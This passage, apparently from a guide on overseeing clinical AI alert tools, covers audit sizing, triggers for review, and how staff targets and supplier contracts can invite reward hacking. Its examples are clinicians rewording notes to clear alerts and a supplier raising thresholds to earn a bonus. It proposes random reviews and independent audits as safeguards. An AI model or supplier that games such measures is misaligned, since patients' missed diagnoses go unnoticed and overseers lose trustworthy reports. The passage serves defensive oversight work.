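An audit needs far fewer tests if the hospital runs both settings. When the hospital in the example first cuts Tool A's alerts by 20%, the change affects only 117 of 10,000 people. Testing all 117 would find about nine who are ill. A random audit of 600 cleared people would find about one missed case after the change, compared with 0.6 before it, and that difference is too small to notice.

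#### What triggers a review

Any of these should start a review:

- alerts rise or fall by more than chance would explain
- sensitivity drops below the floor, overall or in any group with enough cases to judge
- the supplier updates the model, or the hospital changes its patients, equipment or disease definition
- the system clears a patient who then suffers serious harm from the disease

A fall in alerts is often the earliest sign of a problem, but managers may welcome it and see no need to investigate. If Tool A examines 10,000 people a month, it will average 585 alerts, and chance will usually move the monthly total by no more than about 50. The first 20% cut removes 117 alerts, so it would show up within a month. The number of sick people found would fall from 90 to about 81, which is within normal monthly variation. A review may find a harmless reason for the fall in alerts, such as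 fewer sick patients in summer.

#### Staff targets and supplier contracts

Giving staff a target can bring back reward hacking even when the system's own objective is sound. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and told each clinician their rate and how they ranked among colleagues. In the AI group, the rate fell from 35–40% to 20%. The measure was reasonable, since raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose last response on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green.

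But a clinician can clear a red alert by improving the patient's care or by rewording the note, and both count equally toward the target. The rate also leaves out the 21% of green visits that had errors. Korom and colleagues do not report that anyone gamed the target, and the fall in doctor-rated errors suggests that much of the improvement was real. A clinic that uses such a target can guard against gaming by having doctors review a random sample of visits that ended in green, and by asking some patients whether the notes describe the care they received.

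If a hospital's contract pays the supplier for a 40% reduction in alerts, the supplier can earn the money by raising the threshold or muting more alerts. The hospital can instead pay for fewer false alarms at a fixed sensitivity, as checked by an auditor the supplier does not choose. The contract should also give the hospital advance notice of every update and access to all the scores, including those below the threshold. Without those scores, the hospital cannot tell which patients an update has stopped flagging.
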